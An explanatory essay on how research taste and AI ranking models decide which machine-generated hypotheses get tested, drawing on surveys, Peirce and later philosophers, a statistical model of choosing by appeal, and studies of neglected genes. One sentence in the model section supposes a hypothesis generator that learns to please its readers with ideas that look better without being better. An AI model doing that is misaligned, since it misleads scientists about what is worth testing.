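# How human research taste biases which AI-generated hypotheses get checked

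## From machine hypothesis to test: where selection happens

Research taste is the judgment, made before anyone knows the results, of which questions, hypotheses or experiments are worth pursuing. Scientists have always needed it because they have more ideas than time and money to test them. AI has widened this gap because programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can write hundreds of hypotheses, more than any laboratory can test.

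A candidate is an untested hypothesis, molecule, material, mathematical conjecture or method, whether proposed by a person or a machine. Checking a candidate means subjecting it to an experiment, a proof or a measured trial. Reading and scoring it does not count, although that is often all a candidate gets. Readers respond to a candidate's appeal, which is how attractive it looks, whether because it is familiar, elegant, apparently plausible or simply hard to overlook. The laboratory needs to know the value of the test, which is what it would gain by running the test, given the probability and importance of each result and the cost. The most appealing candidate may well be the one most worth testing, but choosing by appeal is a problem when it isn't.

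Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that this choice has become more pressing. It starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as conjectures and refutations. In its account, AI agents, programs that plan and carry out many-step tasks using tools, have made conjectures plentiful and easy to produce. Refutations remain slow and expensive because they still depend on cells, instruments and institutions. The paper mostly proposes adding capacity, through bench time for hire in public laboratories and investment in automated ones.

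Google DeepMind builds such agents and has an interest in finding places to test their output, but the diagnosis has support elsewhere. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls the change a "scarcity inversion", in which hypotheses become easy to produce compared with the experiments that would test them. R&D World reports a similar view from Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's hypothesis-generating agent, Co-Scientist, and sees the constraint moving from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. More bench time would shorten the queue of experiments, but somebody would still have to decide which to run first.

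### How long the queue is

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 working scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom by a team from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and several universities. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the comparison point as three years earlier. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection. When asked what held research back most, 24% named physical experiments and data collection, the most common answer. In the physical sciences and engineering, the figure was 30%.

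The same scientists spend a good deal of time checking AI output. About three-quarters of them said that AI saved them time. Among those who reported a net saving, the average was just under seven hours a week, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Mihai Codreanu, quoted in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, says that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is over an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

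Gamble (2026), who interviewed Codreanu, explains in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that "checking" means reviewing code or a proof in some fields and running a laboratory experiment in others. The term therefore covers more than testing a hypothesis, and the total hours spent checking include both reading for errors and laboratory work.

The self-reports show only that about two in five of these scientists feel the backlog is growing, not how many hypotheses it contains. A backlog can grow even while testing increases, and more than 80% of the respondents said that their research output had risen over the three years. It can also grow because people now write down ideas that they would once have forgotten. Memory over three years is unreliable, and Hall points out that the team recruited through online panels, which may have brought in too many frequent AI users. Most importantly,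 Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at how good the waiting hypotheses were, though he suspects that many are worth considering. If nearly all of them were poor, leaving them untested would do little harm.

Still, choosing well matters more when the queue is longer. Sina gives a hypothetical example of a group that used to produce ten candidates a month and test eight. With AI, it produces a hundred and tests ten. The number of candidates that bad taste could waste each month therefore rises from two to ninety.

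### One run, from 1,000 candidates to 3 tests

Selection happens in several places, some of them hard to see. Imagine a group of kidney researchers looking for an existing drug that slows scarring of the kidney. Finding a new use for an old drug is called drug repurposing, and real runs look much like this one. *Conjecture Machines* describes a search for drugs against liver scarring, by Gary Peltz of Stanford University with Co-Scientist, that ended with five drugs being tested on human liver cells. The numbers below are made up. The last column shows how many of the remaining drugs would really work, which nobody in the group could know.

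| Stage | Who or what decides | Drugs remaining | Of these, would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All existing drugs | nobody yet | 4,000 | 40 |
| Generation | a language model | 1,000 | 20 |
| Ranking | a second model | 30 | 6 |
| Reading | the head of the group | 3 | 1 |
| Publication | the group | 1 | 1 |

Half of the working drugs drop out before anybody has rejected anything, because the model never proposed them. A generator's range can also stop growing. DeBardeleben describes a study by Pal and colleagues of a system that built a graph of linked concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the system kept adding concepts, but they no longer took the graph any farther from its starting point. According to Google DeepMind, agents tuned for caution can drift towards safe and known ideas, while those tuned for originality are more likely to go astray. Scientists exploring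 research directions often ask a model to propose what to investigate, as Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier*, which analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT.

Next, a second model compares the 1,000 proposals and keeps 30. This step discards fourteen more working drugs before any person has read about them. DeBardeleben separates this decision, about where to spend machine effort, from the later one about scarce laboratory time, and argues that a computational search can range widely because its mistakes cost comparatively little. They do cost less money, but a low rank from the model eliminates a good candidate as finally as a failed experiment would, and leaves less of a record.

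The head of the group has an afternoon to read 30 one-page proposals. One names a protein that she has studied for ten years. Another has a mechanism simple enough to draw on a napkin. Features like these make a candidate salient, meaning that it readily draws attention whatever its merits. She picks three proposals and passes over five drugs that would have worked. She may have good reasons for her choices, but nobody records them.

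The laboratory tests the three drugs. One slows scarring in cultured cells and two do nothing. The group publishes the success and leaves the failures in a notebook, where the next group's model cannot find them and may well propose the same drugs again. This loss is different because it involves no working drug, only the knowledge that two others don't work. For this reason, DeBardeleben wants automated laboratories to record rejected and failed proposals, along with the conditions and uncertainty of each negative result.

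With one success in three tests, the group had a hit rate (the share of tested candidates that succeed) of 33%. This is weak evidence of good taste, because six of the 30 shortlisted drugs would have worked, and three picked at random would have included at least one of them about half the time. The group cannot calculate these odds because of the selective-labels problem: outcomes exist only for the candidates that somebody decided to test, so nobody can tell from the record how good the rejected ones were.

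The table can also make the selection look worse than it was. Of the 40 working drugs, 39 went unfound, but the budget allowed only three tests. Better choices could have found at most two more drugs, and the other 37 would have been missed anyway.

### Selection and bias

Passing over 997 candidates is therefore no fault in itself. Whether the choice went wrong depends on the value of the tests, which one can write out roughly as

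value of a test = (chance of success × gain from success) + (chance of failure × gain from learning of the failure) − cost.

Two of the shortlisted drugs each need a $10,000 experiment. One is a close relative of a medicine that kidney doctors already prescribe. It has a 30% chance of working, but success is worth only $100,000 because the drug would improve little on existing treatment. The other is an old antifungal with an unfamiliar mechanism. It has a 5% chance of working, but success would open a new line of treatment worth $1 million. If nothing is learned from failures, the expected value after costs is $20,000 for testing the familiar drug and $40,000 for testing the antifungal. Someone who considers only which drug is more likely to work will test the familiar one, and over many such choices this raises the programme's hit rate but lowers its value.

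Failures often teach something. There is more reason to test the antifungal if a negative result would rule out a mechanism on which ten other candidates depend. DeBardeleben similarly argues that a simulation whose own result matters little may still deserve to go first if it settles much of what comes after.

Cost, safety and prior odds all affect the value of a test, so rejecting a candidate on those grounds is legitimate. A drug that poisons the kidney offers little gain even if it stops the scarring, and a proposal that contradicts well-established chemistry has poor odds. Selection is biased when it departs systematically from the value of the test, so that the same kind of candidate repeatedly gets too many or too few tests. Someone whose bad guesses lean in no particular direction wastes tests but isn't biased in this sense. Both professors and ranking models can be biased.

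Bias is hard to distinguish from sound judgment when researchers choose which hypotheses to test. An expert's sense that an idea is implausible is partly an estimate of its odds, and may be based on years of failed experiments. Familiar candidates can also be cheaper to test, since the laboratory already owns the materials and knows the procedure. So a finding that scientists prefer familiar hypotheses does not by itself establish a bias. Stronger evidence would come from choices between candidates of equal value, or from test results for candidates researchers would not have chosen.

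Laboratories also cannot always judge candidates one at a time, because the value of a test depends partly on what else the laboratory is testing. DeBardeleben warns that every project in a programme may look plausible while all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption, and argues that facilities should reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn it.

### Cheap and dear checking

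How much harm a biased choice can do depends on the resources needed to check a hypothesis. In mathematics, an agent can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then verifies that it is correct. When a check takes very few resources, a program can test many candidates and select among them by their results. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind agent, does this. Given a problem in code and a way to score solutions, it generates many solutions, keeps the highest-scoring ones and uses them to generate new ones.

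DeBardeleben illustrates the pace with the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest network in which no point has more than a set number of links and no two points are more than a set number of steps apart. In 2026, up to 7 October, contributors to a public table of records for 126 versions of the problem replaced 192 records across 80 of the 126 entries. Reporting was patchy in earlier years, and the count cannot prove that AI caused the burst.

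Human attention is scarce even in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced when given about 4,000 open problems. Thang Luong, who led work on a proof-writing agent at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion", in which results arrive faster than people can review them. Taste then influences which problems people pose and which proofs they read.

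Much machine-learning research also runs entirely on computers. A new method can be tested on a benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks. Such tests take relatively few resources, though Codreanu mentioned to Gamble the cost of large simulations, access to computing power and the need for good data and benchmarks.

Testing the kidney drug, by contrast, requires somebody to obtain the compound, grow the cells and wait for them. A drug that passes still faces animal studies, clinical trials, ethical review and regulators. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that existing systems are mostly limited to automating some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

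DeBardeleben partly accepts the objection that better AI will also make choosing easy, since choosing is a kind of reasoning. Agents can improve the analysis behind a decision, but they cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. Codreanu is more hopeful, and suggested to Gamble that AI could score hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. By Gamble's account, the difficulty lies in deciding what to optimise, because a test that is easy to run may be scientifically incremental and an expensive, uncertain one may be worth far more.

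The cost of testing also affects which questions scientists take up. Sina reports that more than 60% of respondents to a survey by Codreanu and colleagues said AI had broadened their outlook or helped them towards more ambitious topics. Yet nearly half said it pushed them towards incremental projects with plentiful data and clear standards of success, and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to try risky, unfamiliar work. Low cost is a good reason to prefer a test, unless a more expensive test would answer a question important enough to justify the extra cost.

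## What theory says about choosing by appeal

### Which hypothesis to test first

In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce advised starting with the hypotheses that are easiest to test. He complained that proposals for hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood" while verifying each one takes time, energy and money. If one hypothesis took two or three days to test and another took a month, Peirce would start with the quicker one, even if it seemed a good deal less likely to be right.

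Testing the less likely hypothesis first can save time. Suppose a laboratory has two rival explanations for a strange result, at most one of which is right, and stops testing once it finds the right one. The first takes 3 days to test and has a 10% chance of being right. The second takes 30 days and has a 40% chance. If the laboratory starts with the quick test, it spends 3 days and then, nine times in ten, another 30, for an average of 30 days. If it starts with the slow test, the average is 31.8 days. Because the quick test takes a tenth of the time, it should go first as long as its hypothesis is more than a tenth as likely as the rival.

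Peirce also warned against relying on such likelihoods, because most of them are subjective. He made an exception for extreme cases, and would send away a man who claimed to turn lead into gold because he lacked the time. He thought that testing a hypothesis does not commit anyone to believing it.

In *Economy of Research*, Peirce considers how to divide a fixed fund of money and energy among investigations. Knowledge that leads to other knowledge is worth more, in proportion to the trouble it saves later. Further detail about the same thing adds less and less value, so a rough first test of a new hypothesis can be a better use of the fund than a very precise test of an old one.

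Choosing hypotheses by cost and reach still leaves far too many to test. Peirce (1901), in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, concluded that people might as well give up many inquiries unless the human mind can guess right much more often than chance. He thought experience had confirmed such an instinct in two areas: mechanical forces, including geometry, and how people and some animals think and feel. In these areas, he would test the simplest hypothesis first, and he was inclined to extend the rule to other subjects. Simple hypotheses are also worth testing first because their consequences are easy to work out, which makes the wrong ones easy to eliminate. This second reason holds even where the instinct fails, so it matters for hypotheses about drugs or alloys, which fall outside the two areas where Peirce saw evidence of good guessing.

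Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, later introduced terms for the difference between testing a theory and believing it. In the context of acceptance, scientists ask whether the evidence entitles them to treat a theory as true. In the context of pursuit, they ask whether it deserves more work. Cabrera traces the dispute over string theory, an ambitious theory of fundamental physics that lacks experimental support, to a confusion between the two contexts, in which both critics and defenders mistake reasons for working on the theory for evidence that it is true.

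What makes an idea worth pursuing is harder to settle. Laudan judged this by how fast a theory had recently been solving problems. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, object that general relativity would have failed this test. The theory flourished for about a decade after 1915, stagnated until the mid-1950s and then revived. Progress was slow during the stagnation partly because few people worked on the theory, so an idea can score badly on Laudan's measure because it is out of fashion.

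Following Peirce, Duerr and Fischer weigh expected gains in knowledge against expected costs. They give the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider as an example of a very safe bet, because physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the particle or ruled it out. Nyrup's *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* develops Peirce's idea into formal models of decision-making. The value of a test, as defined earlier, is a simple model of this kind.

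In *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Fischer points out that this calculation is harder for experiments, because there are often several ways to investigate one question and one experiment may bear on several questions. A kidney laboratory that can test eight drugs on a single batch of cells should therefore compare batches as well as drugs. Elsewhere, Fischer treats features such as precision and a clear signal as signs of a worthwhile experiment. Some of these features raise the gain, and others reduce the cost. Penn and Bauer think funders should adjust their support as a project develops instead of judging its worth only once.

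Choosing partly by appeal can be rational on these accounts. Duerr and Fischer treat simplicity and familiarity as rough signs that an idea will take few resources to investigate, and explanatory power and coherence as signs of promise. They also allow reasoning, such as analogy, that they would not accept as proof. But they assume an idealised judge who is competent and impartial, and their account does not show that any actual scientist's or model's assessments of promise are accurate.

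### Beauty as a guide to truth

Some of the best physicists of the twentieth century relied heavily on their sense of beauty. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature* (1963) that beauty in an equation matters more than agreement with experiment. He based this on a story he had heard from Erwin Schrödinger, who had looked for a beautiful equation for the electron and found one. When Schrödinger applied it to hydrogen, the results disagreed with experiment. He put the work aside for months, then published a rougher version that agreed. The first equation had failed because nobody yet knew that the electron has spin. Dirac concluded that Schrödinger should have trusted his first equation.

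The story only partly supports Dirac. The abandoned equation, now called the Klein–Gordon equation, describes particles without spin. The electron, which has spin, needed a different equation, which Dirac found in 1928, so Schrödinger was right to take the measurements as evidence against his first one. But that equation was still worth keeping for the particles it does describe. In Laudan's terms, its beauty was a good reason to pursue it, but not to accept it as an account of the electron.

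A better argument supports Dirac's remark. A broad theory makes predictions only with the help of further assumptions about the apparatus and the conditions, so when a prediction fails, either the theory or one of those assumptions may be false. Some false theories also pass every test anyone has thought of. McAllister (1996), in *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, explains that a reliable sense of beauty would help with both problems, because scientists could use it to avoid rejecting good theories over misleading failures and to identify bad ones that happen to fit the data.

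Dirac used his taste in both ways. The second led him to reject quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles, because the calculations required physicists to cancel infinite quantities in a way he found ugly. Its predictions nonetheless agreed with measurement to within a few parts per million by the end of the 1940s.

Roger Penrose, whom McAllister quotes, describes something closer to choosing a hypothesis. When he had two possible solutions to a problem in his work on relativity, he often found that the more attractive one turned out to be true. This is the right comparison because it includes the less attractive solution. But it is one exceptional mathematician's recollection, with no count of the cases, and attractive guesses that proved right are easy to remember.

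The mathematician Henri Poincaré explained how a sense of beauty could select useful ideas. In a chapter that Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* reproduces at length, he supposes that the unconscious mind forms great numbers of combinations of ideas, nearly all of them useless. Only those that appeal to the mathematician's sense of elegance reach consciousness. He argues that elegant combinations tend to be useful because their parts fit together so well that the mind can take in the whole and still see the details, and because this kind of order suggests a mathematical law.

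Poincaré admitted that his sudden insights sometimes failed when he tried to prove them, and that the false ones would nearly always have been elegant if true. He took this as confirmation that ideas reached his consciousness because of their elegance. It also means that some false ideas were selected this way, so he still needed proofs. He thought almost all the combinations that never reached consciousness were worthless, but neither he nor anyone else could have checked.

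Ivanova, in *Aesthetics in Science*, reads Poincaré as making a more modest claim. On this reading, science aims to grasp the relations among phenomena, and simplicity and unity help people do so. Beauty can then be a guide to understanding even if it is not a guide to truth. This gives someone deciding what to test some reason to favor a hypothesis that would bring order to a confused field, since the gain would be large if it were right, but its chance of being right has to be judged separately.

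McAllister's reply to Dirac is that scientists come to see beauty in what has already succeeded, a process he calls the "aesthetic induction". A scientific community weights each aesthetic property, such as a form of symmetry, in proportion to the recent success of theories that have it. When visual theories do well, scientists begin to like them and expect the next one to do well too, mostly without noticing.

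Because the weight depends on a whole set of theories, it changes slowly. If nine of ten symmetrical theories have succeeded and an eleventh fails, the success rate drops only from 90% to 82%. Scientists' taste therefore lags behind the evidence, and they favour new theories that resemble the old ones. This may do little harm in a settled field, but it will count against a good new theory that looks unlike its predecessors.

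McAllister thinks the induction might lead scientists to a kind of beauty that correlates with truth, and argues that it is at least as likely to succeed as any other method. He sees little sign that it has succeeded yet, because if it had, the practical benefit of choosing theories for their beauty would be much more obvious by now.

Ivanova raises several objections to McAllister's account. The standard model of particle physics is complex and enormously successful, yet it has not given physicists a taste for complexity. The philosopher Ulianov Montano holds that simplicity and unity have stayed in favour throughout the history of science. Ivanova also cites an experiment by Meskin and colleagues in which repeated exposure to bad art did not make people like it more. That result counts against the idea that familiarity alone creates beauty, but it is weaker evidence against McAllister,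 whose mechanism depends on success as well as exposure. If some tastes never respond to success, however, there is even less reason to trust them as guides to what will succeed next.

McAllister's induction can correct itself only if somebody develops and tests theories that lack the favoured properties. If taste also decides what gets tested, unattractive kinds of theory will get few tests, have few successes, and so stay unattractive. One case whose history can be examined is physicists' long attachment to "naturalness", a preference about the numbers in their equations.

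### A model of the choice

How much does a laboratory lose if appeal and value agree only in part? A simple model gives figures. Each candidate has two scores, its appeal A and the value V of testing it. Both scores follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of candidates then score between −1 and 1, and only about one in 740 scores above 3. The correlation between appeal and value is r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. In symbols,

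V = r × A + √(1 − r²) × E

where E is everything about a candidate's value that its appeal does not reveal. The laboratory has N candidates and tests the k most appealing. Its choice ignores E, so E averages zero among the chosen candidates, and

mean value of those tested = r × mean appeal of those tested.

Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation r between appeal and value is 0.3, so that appeal accounts for 9% of the variation in value, and that the laboratory can run ten tests. Measuring the real correlation in a given field requires experiments that test both preferred and unpreferred hypotheses.

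| Candidates | Mean value of the ten tested | Mean value of the ten best | Share of the ten best that the laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 1.73 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 2.65 | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 3.35 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.18 | 3.95 | 0.4% |

With more candidates to choose from, the laboratory tests better ones on average but misses a larger share of the best. At N = 1,000 it tests about 6% of the ten best, so it often tests none of them. At N = 100,000 it nearly always tests none.

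The share falls because the appeal needed to get a test rises faster than the appeal of the most valuable candidates. Among 1,000 candidates, the ten most valuable have a mean appeal of 0.3 × 2.65, or about 0.8, while a candidate needs about 2.3 to get a test. Among 100,000, the ten most valuable have a mean appeal of about 1.2, but a candidate needs 3.7. In both cases, one of the ten gets tested only if its appeal is well above their average.

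The laboratory is still better off with 100,000 candidates than with 1,000. It is also right to choose by appeal if it knows nothing else about them, since a random choice would give a mean value of zero. But the benefit of choosing better grows with the number of candidates. Increasing r by 0.1 raises the mean value of the tested hypotheses by about 0.26 standard deviations when there are 1,000 candidates and by about 0.39 when there are 100,000.

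Better judgment can also offset much of the coverage lost when more candidates are generated. With r = 0.6, the laboratory would test about 5% of the ten best of 100,000 candidates, almost as large a share as with r = 0.3 and 1,000 candidates. To match that 5% with r still at 0.3, it would need to run nearly 300 tests instead of ten.

The model favors mass generation by assuming that the extra candidates are as good as the first thousand and that their appeal is just as informative. A generator that learns to please its readers may produce hypotheses that look better without being better, which lowers r. If r fell from 0.3 to 0.2 as the pool grew from 1,000 to 100,000, the mean value of the ten tested would stay at 0.79, so the laboratory would gain nothing from the 99,000 extra candidates.

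### Why the chosen candidates disappoint

Scientists who assume that a hypothesis is as valuable as it is appealing will be disappointed. The ten most appealing of 1,000 candidates have a mean appeal of 2.65 and a mean value of 0.79, a shortfall of about 1.9 standard deviations. With 100,000 candidates, the shortfall grows to about 2.8. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the most appealing of many candidates is likely to be less valuable than it seems.

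This happens even when nobody favours any particular kind of hypothesis, so a run of disappointing tests does not prove bias. A laboratory can correct for this by multiplying each candidate's appeal by r before deciding what to expect. If r is the same for all candidates, their order does not change, but the laboratory can judge more realistically whether the best one is worth testing.

When r differs between fields, ranking candidates by expected value can give a different order from ranking them by appeal. Suppose one candidate has an appeal of 2.5 and comes from a field where r is 0.3, and another has an appeal of 1.5 and comes from a field where r is 0.6. Their expected values are 0.75 and 0.9, so the less appealing one should go first. Appeal therefore deserves a larger discount in fields where intuition has a poor record.

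### Ten laboratories and one taste

Suppose ten laboratories, instead of one, each choose ten of the same 1,000 candidates to test, with r = 0.3 for every laboratory. If they share one taste, they all choose the same ten candidates, and 90 of their 100 tests are repeats that only check the results of the other ten. If their tastes are equally good but their errors are independent, they test about 92 different candidates. The mean value per test is the same, but the tests cover 43% of the ten best candidates instead of 6%.

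| Arrangement | Different candidates tested | Share of the ten best tested |
|---|---|---|
| One taste, everyone tests the top ten | 10 | 6% |
| One taste, laboratories divide up the top 100 | 100 | 31% |
| Independent tastes, no coordination | about 92 | 43% |
| Laboratories average their independent ratings and divide up the top 100 | 100 | 79% |

Dividing up the list removes the duplication, but the laboratories have to go further down a ranking based on one fallible taste, and the mean value of their tests falls to about 0.53. They do best by averaging their independent ratings before dividing the list. The errors partly cancel, and the average rating has a correlation of about 0.7 with value. If all ten laboratories instead tested the same top ten from the averaged list, they would cover only about 27% of the best hypotheses.

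Independent tastes also have a drawback if they come with poor judgment, because the average test is then less valuable. Ten laboratories whose independent tastes each had an r of only 0.1 would still test about 18% of the ten best candidates, three times the share tested by laboratories with one shared taste and an r of 0.3. But the mean value of their tests would be a third as high. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more valuable the very best candidates are than merely good ones.

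Philosophers of science have long favoured some variety for related reasons. Duerr and Fischer note that rival theories can easily coexist while scientists are still exploring them, and their account allows competent judges to disagree. The figures are a reason to preserve such disagreement even when all the judges are equally good.

Real tastes fall between the two extremes. Scientists in one field read the same papers and learn from the same teachers. Laboratories that use the same AI model to rank hypotheses may be even less independent. DeBardeleben compares the danger to a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, that discards alternatives before exploring them properly. He suggests using several models that start from different assumptions or methods, but warns that agreement among them means little if they share training data and fail in the same ways. In the theoretical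 model, averaging ten ratings with the same error leaves r at 0.3.

### Finding out whether the taste is any good

All these calculations take r as given, but a laboratory does not know its own r and cannot simply work it out from its records, because of the selective-labels problem. A bank has the same problem judging its loan officers, because it never learns whether the applicants they turned away would have repaid.

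A laboratory's records can make its taste look better or worse than it is. A high hit rate may come from a good pool of candidates rather than skill in choosing, as the kidney example showed. A laboratory that compares appeal with outcome among its tested candidates will underestimate its taste, because those candidates were all highly appealing and so differ little in appeal. In the model with 1,000 candidates and r = 0.3, the correlation among those that pass the bar is only about 0.1, and the head of the laboratory might conclude that her judgment was nearly worthless.

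One remedy is to set aside part of the budget for testing rejected candidates that the laboratory picks at random. If the head of the laboratory instead picks the rejects she now thinks deserve a second chance, she is selecting by taste again, and the laboratory learns little about the other rejects.

Suppose the laboratory tests 20 random rejects and none works. If the hit rate among the rejects were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)²⁰. This drops to 5% when p is about 14%, so the laboratory can be 95% confident that the hit rate among its rejects is below 14%. That bound is reassuring if its chosen candidates succeed half the time, but much less so if they succeed one time in ten. With 990 rejects, a rate just under 14% would still mean more than 130 missed successes. To lower the bound to 1%, the laboratory would need about 300 random tests without a hit.

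It also matters which rejected drugs the laboratory samples. In the kidney example, the model and the head of the group rejected 997 of the 1,000 generated drugs, and 19 of those would have worked. Twenty random tests from the 997 would find none of them about two times in three. The 27 drugs that she read about and rejected included five that would have worked, so five random tests from that group would find at least one about two times in three. The second sample gives much more information about her judgment, but it doesn't test the model's ranking.

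In the model, if a laboratory with 1,000 candidates gives one of its ten tests to a randomly chosen reject, it replaces the tenth most appealing candidate, whose expected value is about 0.7, with one whose expected value is about zero. The mean value of its ten tests drops from 0.79 to 0.72, a loss of about 9%. Collecting the 20 results at one random test a month would take 20 months and, at $10,000 an experiment, cost $200,000.

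Somebody who has waited a year for laboratory time may reasonably object that a random quota wastes scarce resources on candidates that nobody believes in. Peirce's concern for economy supports this objection, particularly since he thought that disproving a single hypothesis could take the whole working lives of several able people. A random quota would be absurd if each test took that much work. It makes more sense where a laboratory can run many tests with few resources and will face the same kind of choice many times, because what it learns about its taste improves every later round.

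A laboratory can also make the quota less wasteful. It can first exclude candidates that are dangerous or impossible to test and then choose at random from the rest, though the result will apply only to the candidates that remain. It can give candidates that were narrowly rejected a higher chance of selection and correct for this in the analysis, as long as it sets the chances in advance. Several laboratories that use the same ranking model can share the work of checking rejected candidates.

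Even then, a laboratory that checks a small quota of rejects learns more about the typical reject than about the best ones. In the model with 1,000 candidates, 20 random rejects would include one of the ten best only about one time in six. A laboratory could therefore find that most of its rejects deserved rejection and still miss the candidates that mattered most. Unless it is willing to change how it chooses when the rejects do well, it would gain more by spending the money on the next most appealing candidates.

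## What earlier science left unchecked

Few laboratories have tested a random sample of the ideas they rejected, so most evidence about past choices comes from counting publications. These counts are most informative when all researchers chose from the same list, as they nearly did with human genes. The Human Genome Project, finished in 2003, gave biologists a catalogue of roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. Machines that measure thousands of genes at once then produced long lists of genes that might matter in a disease, years before language models wrote hypotheses.

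### The genes everybody already knew

Kinases are enzymes that switch other proteins on and off, and several cancer drugs work by blocking them. In *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011) counted the papers on each of the 518 human kinases in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Up to 2002, when a map of the whole family appeared, 84% of the papers covered 50 kinases. The same 50 accounted for 77% of papers from 2003 to 2008 and 74% in 2009, while the 300 least-studied kinases shared 5%. The three kinases that gained the most attention had all acquired a genetic link to a human disease. The team found similar concentration in other protein families, and also made its case in *Nature* in "Too many roads not taken".

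Heavily studied genes may deserve the attention if biologists found the important genes first. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) examined this across the whole genome in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait or a poor tolerance for damaging mutations. Attention therefore follows importance to some extent, but the most-studied genes received 13 times as much attention on average, which the team considers out of proportion.

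That comparison is suggestive at best, because attention need not be proportional to importance. A gene that is three times as likely to matter might deserve ten times the work if each discovery about it leads to several more. It might also deserve less than three times the work because, as Peirce argued, further detail about the same thing adds less and less.

The team collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and the amount of its protein in cells, and trained a model to predict how many papers each gene had. For genes left out of the training, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64. Fifteen of the features predicted almost as well as all 430, and scientists had long suspected that these fifteen affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. When the team added the number of papers on related genes in other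 species, the correlation rose to 0.87. Early discovery also had a lasting effect. The 16% of genes that had at least one paper by 1991 received 49% of the attention in 2015.

Research funding followed the same pattern. The model predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on each gene with a correlation of 0.70. A model that used only the gene's recorded links to diseases reached 0.43, and adding those links to the first model raised its correlation only to 0.73. The 0.43 may overstate how much medical need guided spending, because heavily studied genes accumulate more recorded disease links.

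### Where the neglected genes drop out

A little-known gene may go unstudied because the machines never detect it, because the scientists who ran the experiment pass over it, or because later scientists don't follow it up. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, traced genes through these stages in 909 papers that reported four kinds of large experiment. CRISPR screens disable genes one at a time to see what changes. Transcriptomic studies measure which genes become more or less active. Affinity purification pulls a protein out of cells along with whatever is attached to it. Genome-wide association studies compare many people's DNA to find variants associated with a trait.

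| Experiment | Papers | Genes flagged | Flagged genes in those papers' titles or abstracts | Flagged genes in titles or abstracts of later papers citing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR screens | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) | 19 (0.2%) |
| Transcriptomics | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) | 692 (3.8%) |
| Affinity purification | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) | 407 (5.1%) |
| Genome-wide association | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) | 319 (30.6%) |

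The small percentages are less striking than they look, because an abstract has room for only a few names and the combined transcriptomic list, at 18,295 genes, includes nearly every protein-coding gene, so being on it means little. The scientists' choice of which genes to name matters more. In the transcriptomic studies, the flagged genes had received about as much earlier attention as human genes in general, while the 161 named ones were far better studied. The same shift towards well-studied genes appeared in all four kinds of experiment, and it remained when the team considered only one random gene from each abstract. Outside the CRISPR screens, it also remained when the team measured popularity by papers from before 2003, so the experiments themselves cannot have made those genes popular.

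The main loss therefore comes between the machine's list and the published paper. In the kidney example, that is when the head of the group reads 30 proposals and picks three. Later scientists mostly repeated the first team's choice or softened it slightly. Association studies are a partial exception, because the genes they flag are already well known. The median flagged gene had more papers than 75% of all genes.

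Richardson and colleagues cannot say at which step between experiment and write-up obscure genes are dropped. They also measured whether a gene was named in an abstract, which differs from whether it was checked. A team may name a gene without testing it further, or test an obscure gene, find nothing and leave it out. But the pattern persists where the medical stakes are high. Richardson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that 44% of the genes on an NIH initiative's list of promising Alzheimer's targets had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. During the pandemic, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that scientists had so far ignored genes flagged by genome-wide experiments unless those genes were already well studied.

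### Tools, money and careers

Taste is only one possible explanation, and some of the others have better evidence. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 factors that other researchers had proposed and found that 33 were associated with whether a paper named a flagged gene. The strongest yes-or-no factor was whether laboratories could get a plasmid, a ring of DNA used to work with the gene, from a public catalogue. In transcriptomic studies, genes affected by a known compound had about four times the odds of being named. However, laboratories tend to make such tools for genes they already study, so the tools may be a result of attention to a gene as well as a cause of it.

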